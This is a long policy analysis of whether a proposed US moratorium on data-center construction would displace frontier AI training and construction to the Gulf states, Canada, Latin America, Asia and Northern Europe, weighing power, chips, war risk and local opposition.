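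A newer method makes pre-training itself less dependent on fast links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what the copies have learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one version. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the resulting model did as well on standard language tests. The sites could also use different generations of chips.

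The test model was small. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI describes as the largest model whose training details it knows, has 2 trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them at a time, 24 times as many as the whole test model. Labs may have gone further in private, but none appears to have reported pre-training a frontier model across an ocean.

Better methods for training a model across several sites would make training easier both in the US and abroad. American labs could combine their existing sites and would have less need for a giant foreign one. But a country that can supply 100 megawatts at each of ten sites, though not a gigawatt at any one, could also host frontier training.

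### Where labs have trained so far

No American lab has publicly reported training a frontier model outside the United States. Labs seldom say where a training run took place, so the best evidence is where their largest groups of chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's largest site at the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with about 200,000. SpaceXAI's main sites and Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are also in the United States.

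This pattern is weak evidence about what labs would do under a ban, because they have never had to choose between training abroad and not expanding at all.

### How long American sites would be enough

Reassigning chips gives training only a one-time increase. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest training runs has grown at least as fast. At that pace, raising training from 30 units to 70 equals about seven months of growth. Outbidding every other American user for chips would add five or six months. Together, these two steps would keep training compute growing at this pace for about 13 months. This is an upper limit, because the other users would not give up all their chips and the labs might not find enough foreign capacity for their inference.

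Labs could gain several more months if the law let them put new chips into existing data centers. According to Epoch AI's documentation, each H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including the equipment around it. A Blackwell chip, Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times as much work. Replacing H100s with Blackwells would therefore give a site about 75 percent more computing power for the same electricity, equivalent to another five months of growth. Chips newer than Blackwell should increase the gain further. The gain would be smaller at sites that already have Blackwells, which made up most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025.

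The Moratorium Act bans "upgrading" without defining it. If the ban covered new chips, labs could still move inference abroad and take over other companies' American chips. But American sites would gradually lose computing power as old chips failed, and all the newest chips would go to other countries unless the US government also blocked their export. A lab could keep training on older American chips, but it would need more of them, and more electricity, for the same run. After a few years, the best place to train a new model would probably be abroad.

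If Congress allowed new chips but not new buildings, companies would have less reason to move training abroad. They would fill American sites with the newest chips first, leaving fewer for foreign builders. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a replacement. Most racks of the newest chips need liquid cooling, so an owner might have to rebuild the pipes and power supply of an older hall, and a court could call that a banned upgrade even if changing the chips was legal.

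In either case, American sites would probably fall behind the trend before foreign ones could take over. Reassigning chips would keep training on trend for at most 13 months, or about 18 if companies could also replace H100s with Blackwells. Even in the UAE, a new site would take almost two years to open. Frontier training would therefore slow before much of it moved, and labs that had reserved foreign sites before the ban would be the first to expand again.

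## Could the Gulf states take the displaced construction?

Of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the fastest to build in. Its government and Saudi Arabia's both want American AI companies as customers. But companies have opened little of what they announced there in 2025, and Iranian drones have since knocked out some of Amazon's data centers in the region. The US government also decides how many advanced chips the Gulf states receive. If a ban began in January 2027, the Gulf could replace at most about a tenth of the lost American construction by the end of 2028, and 2 or 3 percent is more likely.

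### What companies have announced and built

In May 2025 President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE with the heads of several American technology companies. On the day he landed in Riyadh, he rescinded the Biden administration's detailed limits on chip exports, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

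The first gigawatt of that campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, owns it and will run it with OpenAI and Oracle. The first 200 megawatts will hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A November 17 press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described this phase as due to open in 2026, so at the end of the year it is either just starting up or late.

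Stargate UAE seems meant mainly for inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's chief executive also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

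The first phase would be small for frontier training. By Epoch AI's conversion, 100,000 Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s, roughly half of what Anthropic had at its Indiana site a year ago. OpenAI's site in New Mexico should have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE. It is G42's biggest customer and has invested $1.5 billion in the company, and SemiAnalysis expected it to be first in line for G42's new chips. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, $15.2 billion would buy about 500 megawatts, though Microsoft may spend part of the money on other things. In April 2026 Latitude Media reported that the Microsoft project, Stargate UAE and a 500-megawatt data center that xAI had announced in Saudi Arabia were all still under construction.

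The Saudi projects mostly involve Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. In October it announced plans with Nvidia to add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026 and continuing in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An American company that Humain has not named will use 50 of those megawatts (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

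Humain's largest site is at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts there and expect to open them in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In February 2025 DataVolt planned to have 1.5 gigawatts running there by 2028, so most of the project is behind schedule. The first customer for Humain's Neom campus is Nebius, which rents out AI chips, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

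Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the UAE are older and run ordinary cloud services. Amazon planned to open its first group of Saudi data centers in December 2026 and to offer up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity with Humain by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

Few of these companies have said whether they will train models in the Gulf. Marks writes in *The Landlord Question* that the region has signed far more inference than training business, partly because the law is unsettled. If an American lab trains a model in Saudi Arabia, for example, it is unclear which country's law governs the model weights.

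### What the Gulf offers

Gulf governments can build power lines quickly because they own the utilities and face little organized opposition. A new line in the United States can involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments.

The Saudi government is also paying for grid connections before it has the chips to use them. In November, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Of this, $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could supply up to a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Developers leaving the United States would be short of grid connections, so this spending could be useful under a ban. At the loan's rate of about $12 million a megawatt, enough chips to use the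 full gigawatt would cost nearly $12 billion.

Cheap electricity matters less than Gulf governments suggest. Saudi Arabia charges cloud data centers 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the average American industrial customer pays about 9 cents. Marks cites a Saudi research center's estimate that this difference cuts the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent, which is hard to believe because most of the cost is chips. The Carnegie estimate for doubled power prices implies that paying the Saudi rate, instead of the 7.5 cents assumed for an American site, would save about $160 million, which is less than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay.

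The Saudi price may also rise. Marks reports a forecast that AI data centers could use up to 11.6 percent of the kingdom's electricity by 2030 if they grow quickly. The government can easily cover the gap between the price and the true cost of power while data centers use 1 percent of the country's electricity, but at 11 percent it might have to pass some of the cost on to them or to other customers.

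Gulf governments also have money to invest, some of it in the American companies they want as customers. The UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States in return for access to American chips. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A ban would stop construction of the American sites, so the UAE could spend the money on data centers at home instead. OpenAI would have a reason to use those data centers, since some of its shareholders would own them.

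### Are American companies already looking to the Gulf?

In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that local opposition is already pushing American companies to consider building abroad. Its evidence is mostly about why companies might build abroad. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, and an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll found that local opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months. New White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could also delay American projects, because imports met 71 percent of American demand for large transformers in 2023.

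OpenAI has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus, twice the size of the whole Abu Dhabi project (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Companies planning to build this much have good reason to consider every country with available power.

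But opposition at home probably did not cause the largest Gulf deals. Companies announced them between May and November 2025, before Sanders introduced the Moratorium Act and before the rise in opposition that the Annenberg poll measured. These data centers would have gone to the Gulf without a ban, so they aren't leakage. Humain's deal with an unnamed American customer, announced in October 2026, fits AGSI's argument better, though the customer's reasons are unknown.

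Jesse Marks, who wrote both AGSI articles, is more skeptical in *The Landlord Question*. American labs have already signed long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom for most of the training compute they will need through 2027, so Saudi Arabia may not find enough Western customers for what it is building. A ban would remove this problem, because much of the compute the labs have reserved would be in American data centers that companies could no longer finish, and the labs would need to replace it. Limits on power, chips and safety would then matter more than a lack of customers.

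### The 2026 strikes

The United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

Six months later, Amazon told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers designed to fail independently. The Bahrain sites were effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other parts of the world (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

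In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

Officials in the UAE are redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The later phases would probably be a network of data centers across the country instead of one site of 26 square kilometers. Officials are considering putting some data centers underground or inside mountains, and adding drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power. G42 says work is going as planned. Two people briefed on the plans expect the first phase to continue with some added protection, but Reuters could not establish how the redesign would affect the cost and schedule of the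 later phases.

Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but also less suitable for pre-training, though it could still serve users well.

### What the war costs a builder

The Carnegie ranking that put the UAE 3.5 percent ahead of the United States ignored the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then tested two war scenarios, which they describe as illustrative and highly uncertain:

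| Scenario | Delay | Rise in costs other than computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of upfront cost | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Construction costs rise in both scenarios because the war has disrupted Emirati ports, including Jebel Ali. Developers may also have to pay engineers more to work in the UAE. The UAE ranks sixth after the long war but would rank fourth after an 18-month delay with no other costs, so the extra construction and insurance costs hurt the UAE more than another six months of delay.

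The insurance figures may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance prices in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that is a yearly price, the rate is 5 percent, at least five times the rate in either scenario. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site. But many ordinary commercial policies don't cover war damage, and Amazon's experience shows that an attack can put a data center out of use for months.

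The war probably matters more for where displaced projects go than for whether they leave the United States. Even in the long-war scenario, a data center in the UAE would lose less than the roughly 11 percent of its value it would lose by waiting two years for an American ban to end. But Finland, Canada and India would all be better choices, and building there would avoid the risk of attack. The Gulf's main advantage would be having open sites with power if the other countries ran out.

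### Power and chips

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

The UAE's grid would struggle to power even the country's own planned data centers. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need about 236 megawatts including cooling, or up to 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, according to the press release in IT Business Net. All data centers in the UAE together used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would use up to 10.3 terawatt-hours a year, or 6 percent of the country's 2025 electricity demand, and the 5-gigawatt campus would use up to 52 terawatt-hours, or 30 percent. These are upper limits because data centers rarely run at full power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the share for the full campus at about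 a quarter.

In March 2026, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast that UAE data centers would use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. That forecast allows for about 3 terawatt-hours of growth, less than a third of what Stargate UAE alone could use. The UAE would need new power plants to host its own projects at full size, even without displaced American ones, and gas turbines are as hard to get there as anywhere else.

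The Gulf states need Washington's approval to import advanced AI chips. The UAE's preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, enough to add about a gigawatt of capacity each year. Actual approvals appear to have been much smaller. According to INSS (2026), an Israeli national security institute, the UAE and Saudi Arabia each had permission for an initial quantity in the tens of thousands. Saudi Compute, an anonymous website that tracks the Saudi projects, puts Humain's approval at 35,000 GB300 chips. At 140 kilowatts for each 72-chip system, those would need only about 70 megawatts.

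These figures cover approvals, not deliveries, and Stargate UAE's first phase alone needs about 100,000 chips. Washington may have approved more since, but Gulf governments still need its permission for every large shipment, so they can't promise a displaced company that its data center will have chips. A new administration could change the terms, and the Moratorium Act's export ban could stop shipments entirely.

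### How much the Gulf could replace by 2028

If a US ban began in January 2027, a newly approved site in the UAE would open in November 2028 at the earliest, based on Carnegie's figure of 22 months. War delays of six months to a year would push that to between May and November 2029. Nearly all the extra capacity running by the end of 2028 would therefore have to come from companies speeding up projects already under way.

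A generous upper limit assumes that the ban caused companies to finish all of the following capacity by then, and that none of it would otherwise have opened until later:

| Project | Capacity brought forward (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, after the first 200 megawatts | 800 |
| xAI in Saudi Arabia | 500 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, estimated from its spending | 500 |
| Oxagon, rest of its first 360-megawatt phase | 260 |
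| Total | 2,060 |

A two-year ban would stop at least roughly 20 gigawatts of construction, at the pace of the large American sites on Epoch AI's list (about 13 gigawatts in 16 months). Building 2 gigawatts in the Gulf would replace at most about 10 percent of that. The Gulf would need about a million Blackwell chips for those 2 gigawatts, which is two full years of the UAE's preliminary allowance.

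For comparison, Techweez (2026) cites a forecast that data center capacity in the whole Middle East and North Africa will grow by 2.3 gigawatts in five years, from 1 gigawatt in 2025 to 3.3 in 2030. Speeding up projects by that much in two years, during or just after a war, would be remarkable. Some of the capacity in the table would probably open by 2028 even if there were no ban, and some would still open later than that under a ban. If the ban brought forward a quarter of the capacity in the table, the Gulf would replace about 2.5 percent of the lost American construction.

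The Gulf could matter more after 2028, when new sites would begin to open and the grid connections that Saudi Arabia is financing might be ready. Before then, labs could rent Gulf chips to serve their users, freeing American chips for training. But even if G42 rented them every chip in the first phase of Stargate UAE, they would get only about a tenth of the 2.4 million H100 equivalents that the five largest labs would need abroad.

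## Could Canada, Latin America, Asia or Northern Europe take it?

The Gulf would probably replace only 2 or 3 percent of the lost construction by the end of 2028, so displaced companies would have to look elsewhere too. Canada is the most likely first choice. Meta is already building a gigawatt campus there, and a gas turbine ordered for Texas would work on a Canadian grid. But Alberta, where developers most want to build, has allocated all the grid capacity it set aside for data centers. India, Brazil and South Korea have planned far more capacity than they have built.

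Companies announced most of the large deals in these regions before Sanders introduced the Moratorium Act in March 2026. Those deals show which places companies like, but they are not leakage, because companies wanted the sites for reasons other than a US ban.

### Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic in Canada

The largest American project in Canada is in Sturgeon County, Alberta, north of Edmonton. In July, Meta (2026) announced it was breaking ground there on a one-gigawatt data center costing more than C$13 billion. According to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*, that sum excludes the chips and the C$4.6 billion gas plant that other companies are building to supply the site. The grid operator has approved 970 megawatts for the first phase, and the finished campus could draw 1,800 megawatts.

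Meta expects its Alberta data center to come online in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029, but the gas plant is four years away, according to The Canadian Press' *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up* (2026). Until the plant opens, Meta can draw on the provincial grid, and Capital Power, a local generator, has agreed to supply 250 megawatts from the second half of 2028. Meta would need another 720 megawatts from other suppliers to fill the first phase before 2030, so the site may run partly empty for a year or more.

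By Epoch AI's conversion, 970 megawatts would run roughly 460,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They would have as much computing power as 1.2 million H100s, which is two and a half times what Anthropic had at its Indiana site at the end of 2025 but less than a quarter of what OpenAI should have in New Mexico by the end of 2028. Chips newer than Blackwell would narrow that gap.

Meta describes the work only as "AI workloads". Quartz (2026) reports that the site will be Meta's largest outside the United States and will serve Meta platforms including Facebook and Instagram. That sounds like inference, but a campus this big could also train a frontier model. Meta's interest predates the Moratorium Act by at least five months. In October 2025, Azernews' *Meta reportedly near deal for AI data center in Alberta* (2025) relayed a report that Meta was close to an agreement with Pembina, one of the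 companies behind the gas plant.

Microsoft said in December 2025 that it would invest more than C$7.5 billion (US$5.42 billion) in Canada over two years, as part of C$19 billion between 2023 and 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft to invest more than $7.5 billion in Canada* (2025). At the price of Stargate UAE, about US$30 billion a gigawatt, the two-year sum would buy around 180 megawatts. In the same announcement, Microsoft (2025) promised to protect Canada's "digital sovereignty" and said the first new capacity would open in the second half of 2026. Customers who care about sovereignty want their data to stay in Canada, so most of this capacity will probably run inference and ordinary cloud services for Canadians.

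Anthropic is the only one of the three whose Canadian project became public after the Moratorium Act. On October 16, 2026, a company executive said that it had leased capacity from the developer EverWind at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, according to Reuters' *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center* (2026). EverWind separately announced more than C$10 billion of spending on the campus and on wind farms, but Anthropic's part is far smaller than that sum suggests. McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre*, reports that Anthropic will get 95 megawatts in late 2027 to power its Claude models. That could run about 45,000 Blackwell chips, a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had in Indiana, and it suits inference much better than frontier training.

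Anthropic was short of compute throughout 2026 and even rented a rival's data center in Memphis, so it had reason enough to sign the Nova Scotia lease. Worry about American restrictions may also have played some part.

### Alberta's power

Alberta wants developers to build $100 billion worth of data centers in five years, according to the real estate news site Connect CRE. How much computing that would buy depends on whether the sum includes chips. Meta is paying about C$13 billion a gigawatt without chips, so C$100 billion would pay for nearly 8 gigawatts of buildings. If the sum includes chips, it would pay for about 2.4 gigawatts at the Stargate UAE price.

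Even 2.4 gigawatts is twice what current rules allow on the grid. Alberta's grid operator, AESO, capped new connections for data centers and other very large users at 1,200 megawatts. It has given 970 of those to the Sturgeon County site and 230 to a project called Keephills. Everyone else must wait for a second phase, as must those two if they want more. According to the provincial government, data centers had asked for about 19,565 megawatts by July 30, 2026, while the most power Alberta has ever used in a single hour is 12,785 megawatts. As in Texas, many of these applications are surely speculative. Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes* counts 70 proposals under consideration.

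Alberta is making developers generate their own electricity in return for faster approvals. Companies had offered to build only about 4,000 megawatts of generation for roughly 20,000 megawatts of proposed data centers, according to The Logic's *Alberta doesn’t have the electricity to power its AI data dreams*. A later plan would let developers use the grid while they build a power plant, but The Logic reports that this temporary supply would be "interruptible", meaning these data centers would lose power first if the province ran short.

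Interruptible power suits training better than inference. A training run can save its progress and resume after a cut, whereas a chatbot that goes offline on a winter evening loses users. Each cut would still idle billions of dollars of chips, so a developer would accept this only if cuts were rare.

Alberta has enough fuel, since it produces about 60 percent of Canada's natural gas, but turbines are hard to get. A developer who left the United States in 2027 and ordered new turbines might wait four years for them. Developers who had already ordered turbines for American sites would do better, since they could ask the manufacturer to ship them to Alberta instead.

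### Canadian opposition

Canadians oppose nearby data centers about as much as Americans do. More than two-thirds oppose having one built near their homes, according to Angus Reid Institute polling cited in BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*. Gallup's figure for AI data centers in the United States is 70 percent. A company that left the United States because of local opposition would face similar opposition in Canada, at least near towns.

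So far Canadian governments have mostly set conditions on data centers rather than halting them. In September 2026 the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, published five principles for data center development. Companies should create local benefits, pay for the electricity costs they cause, use little water, be open about local effects, and bring "strategic value" to Canada. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the 23 companies that signed. The principles don't define their terms precisely and carry no penalties, and Solomon left enforcement to the provinces. By signing, OpenAI showed some interest in building in Canada but made no binding commitment.

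Alberta's proposed rules have more force. The provincial government introduced Bill 42 on November 18, 2026. According to the Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026), the bill would bar data centers of 10 megawatts or more within 600 metres of the nearest home, on irrigated land and on the best farmland, which covers about 14 million acres, or a little under a tenth of the province. Cooling systems would have to use almost no water. Developers would have to pay for their own power infrastructure and could not pass the cost on to other customers. Johnson and Farrell report in *Alberta government proposes data centre buffer zone for homes, some farm land* (2026) that the water standards would not apply to the gas plants that run the data centers, and that Meta's campus and other projects well under way would be exempt.

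Bill 42 would probably not turn away many displaced projects. Alberta has plenty of poor farmland far from houses, Meta already plans a cooling system that uses no water in operation, and the head of Capital Power praised the bill for giving investors certainty. The exemption favors companies that got there early, though.

Some Canadians want to go much further. In August 2026 eight environmental and community groups asked the federal and Alberta governments for a moratorium on very large AI data centers and their power plants until the public knows their full effects. In their letter, the Council of Canadians' *A moratorium on AI data centres*, they object that officials let three projects skip a full environmental assessment. One of them, Synapse, would need 1,400 megawatts, about as much as Edmonton, and another, Wonder Valley, would need a 7,500-megawatt power plant. In *Statement from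 Stephen Legault*, Legault makes the same complaint for Environmental Defence and adds that nearly every large proposal in Alberta comes with a new gas plant.

The letter also points out that Alberta has imposed moratoriums before, on coal and on renewable energy projects. It could do the same to data centers. That seems unlikely while the government is courting $100 billion of them, but even a milder step, such as requiring full assessments, could add months to projects whose value depends mostly on speed.

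Support for data centers is mixed in the rest of Canada. Hamilton, Ontario, rejected a one-year moratorium in July, and the provincial Green Party called for a halt across Ontario, according to The Pointer's *Green Party calls for province-wide halt on AI data centres* (2026). City staff in Mississauga warned that a moratorium could scare off billions of dollars in investment, a local version of the argument that a US ban would push data centers abroad. In Nova Scotia, Global News' *Boon or boondoggle?* reports that one opponent of the EverWind campus lives more than 200 kilometers away from it.

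The US government may be a bigger obstacle than local opposition. President Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, but a former federal adviser quoted in *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada* (Riehl, 2026) expects the threat to "blow over".

By these figures, Canada could replace at most roughly 8 percent of the capacity lost to a ban. At the pace of the large American sites on Epoch AI's list, a ban from January 2027 to the end of 2029 would stop about 29 gigawatts. If the ban led Meta to finish all 1,800 megawatts in Alberta by then, instead of the first 970, the extra 830 would replace about 3 percent of that. Three more campuses of 500 megawatts each would replace another 5 percent, but their developers would all need to use turbines they had already ordered for other sites.

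### Latin America

Barnes (2026) suggested in the New Republic article *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that big technology companies may look to Latin America for "a more pliant environment" as American voters in both parties turn against data centers. The region has land, and Brazil has a great deal of renewable electricity. But American companies have so far built mostly ordinary cloud data centers there, and the people living near them have not readily accepted them.

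Google planned a large data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. In early 2024 an environmental court told officials to reconsider its permit because their review had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer that would have supplied its cooling water. Google later said it would start the process over with an air-cooled design. The dispute began years before the Moratorium Act and concerned a far smaller site than AI companies now want. It suggests that a gigawatt campus near a Chilean city would face a long fight, though a campus in the northern desert, near the solar farms, might not.

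Mexico is the best placed to serve Americans. Querétaro, a dry state north of Mexico City where Microsoft and Amazon both run data centers, is about 1,400 kilometers from Dallas, so a signal could make the round trip in as little as 14 milliseconds. A round trip between São Paulo and New York takes at least 77 milliseconds. In September 2025 the American developer CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in Querétaro, designed for 900 megawatts, that would provide buildings and power for other companies' chips. Residents have objected to data centers there during droughts, and the state's power lines are already strained, so the 900 megawatts could take many years to arrive. The campus would suit inference for American users very well. Training doesn't need to be close to users, so companies building for it would have little reason to choose Querétaro and wait for electricity.

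Argentina has the largest plan tied to an American AI lab. In October 2025, before the Moratorium Act, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with an energy company, Sur Energy, for a data center of up to 500 megawatts that could cost as much as $25 billion. The letter doesn't commit either company to build it, and lenders charge more in Argentina because the country has defaulted on its debts so often. Even at full size, the project would be half as large as Meta's in Alberta.

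Brazil has the most capacity announced, 2.5 gigawatts by Europe 2031's count. Its windy, sunny northeast often has more electricity than the power lines to the south can carry, so the grid operator orders wind and solar farms there to cut output. A data center beside those farms could use some of the wasted power, but it would need hydropower or gas at night. The best-known project in the northeast, at the port of Pecém in Ceará, is for Chinese-owned TikTok, and members of the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, have protested against it. American plans in Brazil are smaller. Microsoft's 2024 pledge of about $2.7 billion over three years would pay for only about 90 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price per megawatt.

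Some American security experts would also steer the biggest training runs away from the region. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends a partnership with Brazil, but it also recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and giving other partners computing power below that level. An administration that followed this advice would allow Brazil chips for inference and smaller models.

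The Carnegie model leaves out Latin America, so there is no comparable estimate of how long a Brazilian or Mexican site would take. I would be surprised if an inexperienced builder there finished faster than the two to three years the model estimates for most countries. I don't expect the region to host gigawatt-scale training this decade.

### Asia

In Asia the gap between pledges and energized capacity, meaning halls that actually have power and chips, is wide. India has the largest pledges.

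Microsoft pledged about US$17 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure in India in December 2025, according to w.media's *Microsoft commits CAD 19 billion investment into AI infrastructure in Canada* (2025). Two months earlier, Google had announced about $15 billion over five years for an AI campus that it plans to build with two Indian companies in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Together, the two commitments would pay for a little over one gigawatt at the Stargate UAE price. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a data center business run by Tata Consultancy Services, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt. All three deals came before the Moratorium Act. Europe 2031 counts 5 gigawatts of announced projects in India, while all of India's data centers had a capacity of only about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025.

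India has enough electricity in total. Its demand peaks at around 250 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus would add less than half a percent to the peak, compared with about 8 percent in Alberta. But getting power to the site takes time because new power lines are slow to build. If Indian projects moved a year faster, India would rise from fifth place to second in the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, ahead of Finland, Canada and the United States.

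Most of the first capacity in India will probably run inference. OpenAI has called India its second-largest market, and many Indian customers, such as banks, have to keep some of their data in the country. Google's campus in Visakhapatnam is the strongest candidate for training, because it is meant to reach gigawatt scale with its own power supply and undersea cables. Activists there have objected to the water and land it would use, but the state government strongly supports the project.

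Malaysia, unlike India, has built more data center capacity than it uses. A displaced American company could rent some of its half-empty halls within months, without waiting for a new power connection, so Malaysia is one of the few places that could absorb extra inference in the first year of a ban, though not much. In mid-2025 all the country's data centers together were using less power than Alberta has allotted to Meta alone.

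The Malaysian government is also becoming more selective about data centers. In 2026 it began restricting those that don't do AI work, to save electricity for those that do, and in late 2025 officials in Johor said they would stop approving the designs that use the most water. AI companies would benefit from the first rule and could comply with the second by cooling their chips in closed loops. Malaysia is unlikely to suit frontier training, mainly because its sites were designed to serve users in Singapore and the region, and none is known to have close to a gigawatt of capacity.

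Japan would host inference for its own users. It has rich customers but a crowded grid, with long queues for a connection around Tokyo. SoftBank avoided some of this problem by buying part of an old Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, which already had a large power supply. It planned a 150-megawatt AI data center there for services it sells with OpenAI, but the supply of such factories is limited. In early 2024, Amazon and Microsoft announced Japanese investments of $15 billion and $2.9 billion, mostly to expand cloud services for local customers. Opposition to data centers is local and fairly ordinary. In Inzai, a Tokyo suburb full of data centers, residents have fought a new one beside a railway station.

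South Korea has the biggest gap between the data centers it has planned and those it has running. Europe 2031 counts 4 gigawatts of announced projects there, but according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the country had no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation in mid-2026. Amazon and the Korean conglomerate SK announced one in Ulsan in June 2025, which is due to reach about 100 megawatts by 2029. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to explore data centers with Samsung and SK, which also make memory for the chips it uses. In the Carnegie model, a Korean site takes 40 months, so a project approved in January 2027 would open in May 2030, after the three years considered here.

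South Korea's high chip rental prices are a reason to build there anyway. They also show that Korean data centers would be for serving users or protecting data, because customers pay extra for nearby capacity for those purposes but gain nothing from having a training run nearby.

### Finland and Norway

Northern Europe looks like the best place for training outside North America. In the Carnegie model, Finland and Canada rank third and fourth, just behind the United States, and both have cheap power and cold air. A hot climate adds only about $60 million to the lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt site, roughly a tenth of what a year's delay costs. Finland's main advantage is therefore that a developer can expect to open there sooner than in Germany or South Korea.

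American companies were building data centers in Finland years before anyone proposed an American ban. Google has run a seawater-cooled data center in a former paper mill at Hamina since 2011 and announced a €1 billion expansion in 2024. Microsoft is building a group of sites around Helsinki and has agreed to pipe their waste heat to homes in the city's suburbs. These projects mainly serve European cloud customers.

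Norway's largest AI site is near Narvik, above the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is plentiful and the lines carrying it south are weak. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would be a customer of the site. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker planned to open it with 230 megawatts and about 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and later add 290 megawatts. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for five years for about $6.2 billion. The first phase is almost the same size as Stargate UAE's and has the same number of chips, but it is not exposed to Iranian drones. OpenAI presented it as a service for users in Norway and the rest of northern Europe, so inference came first there too.

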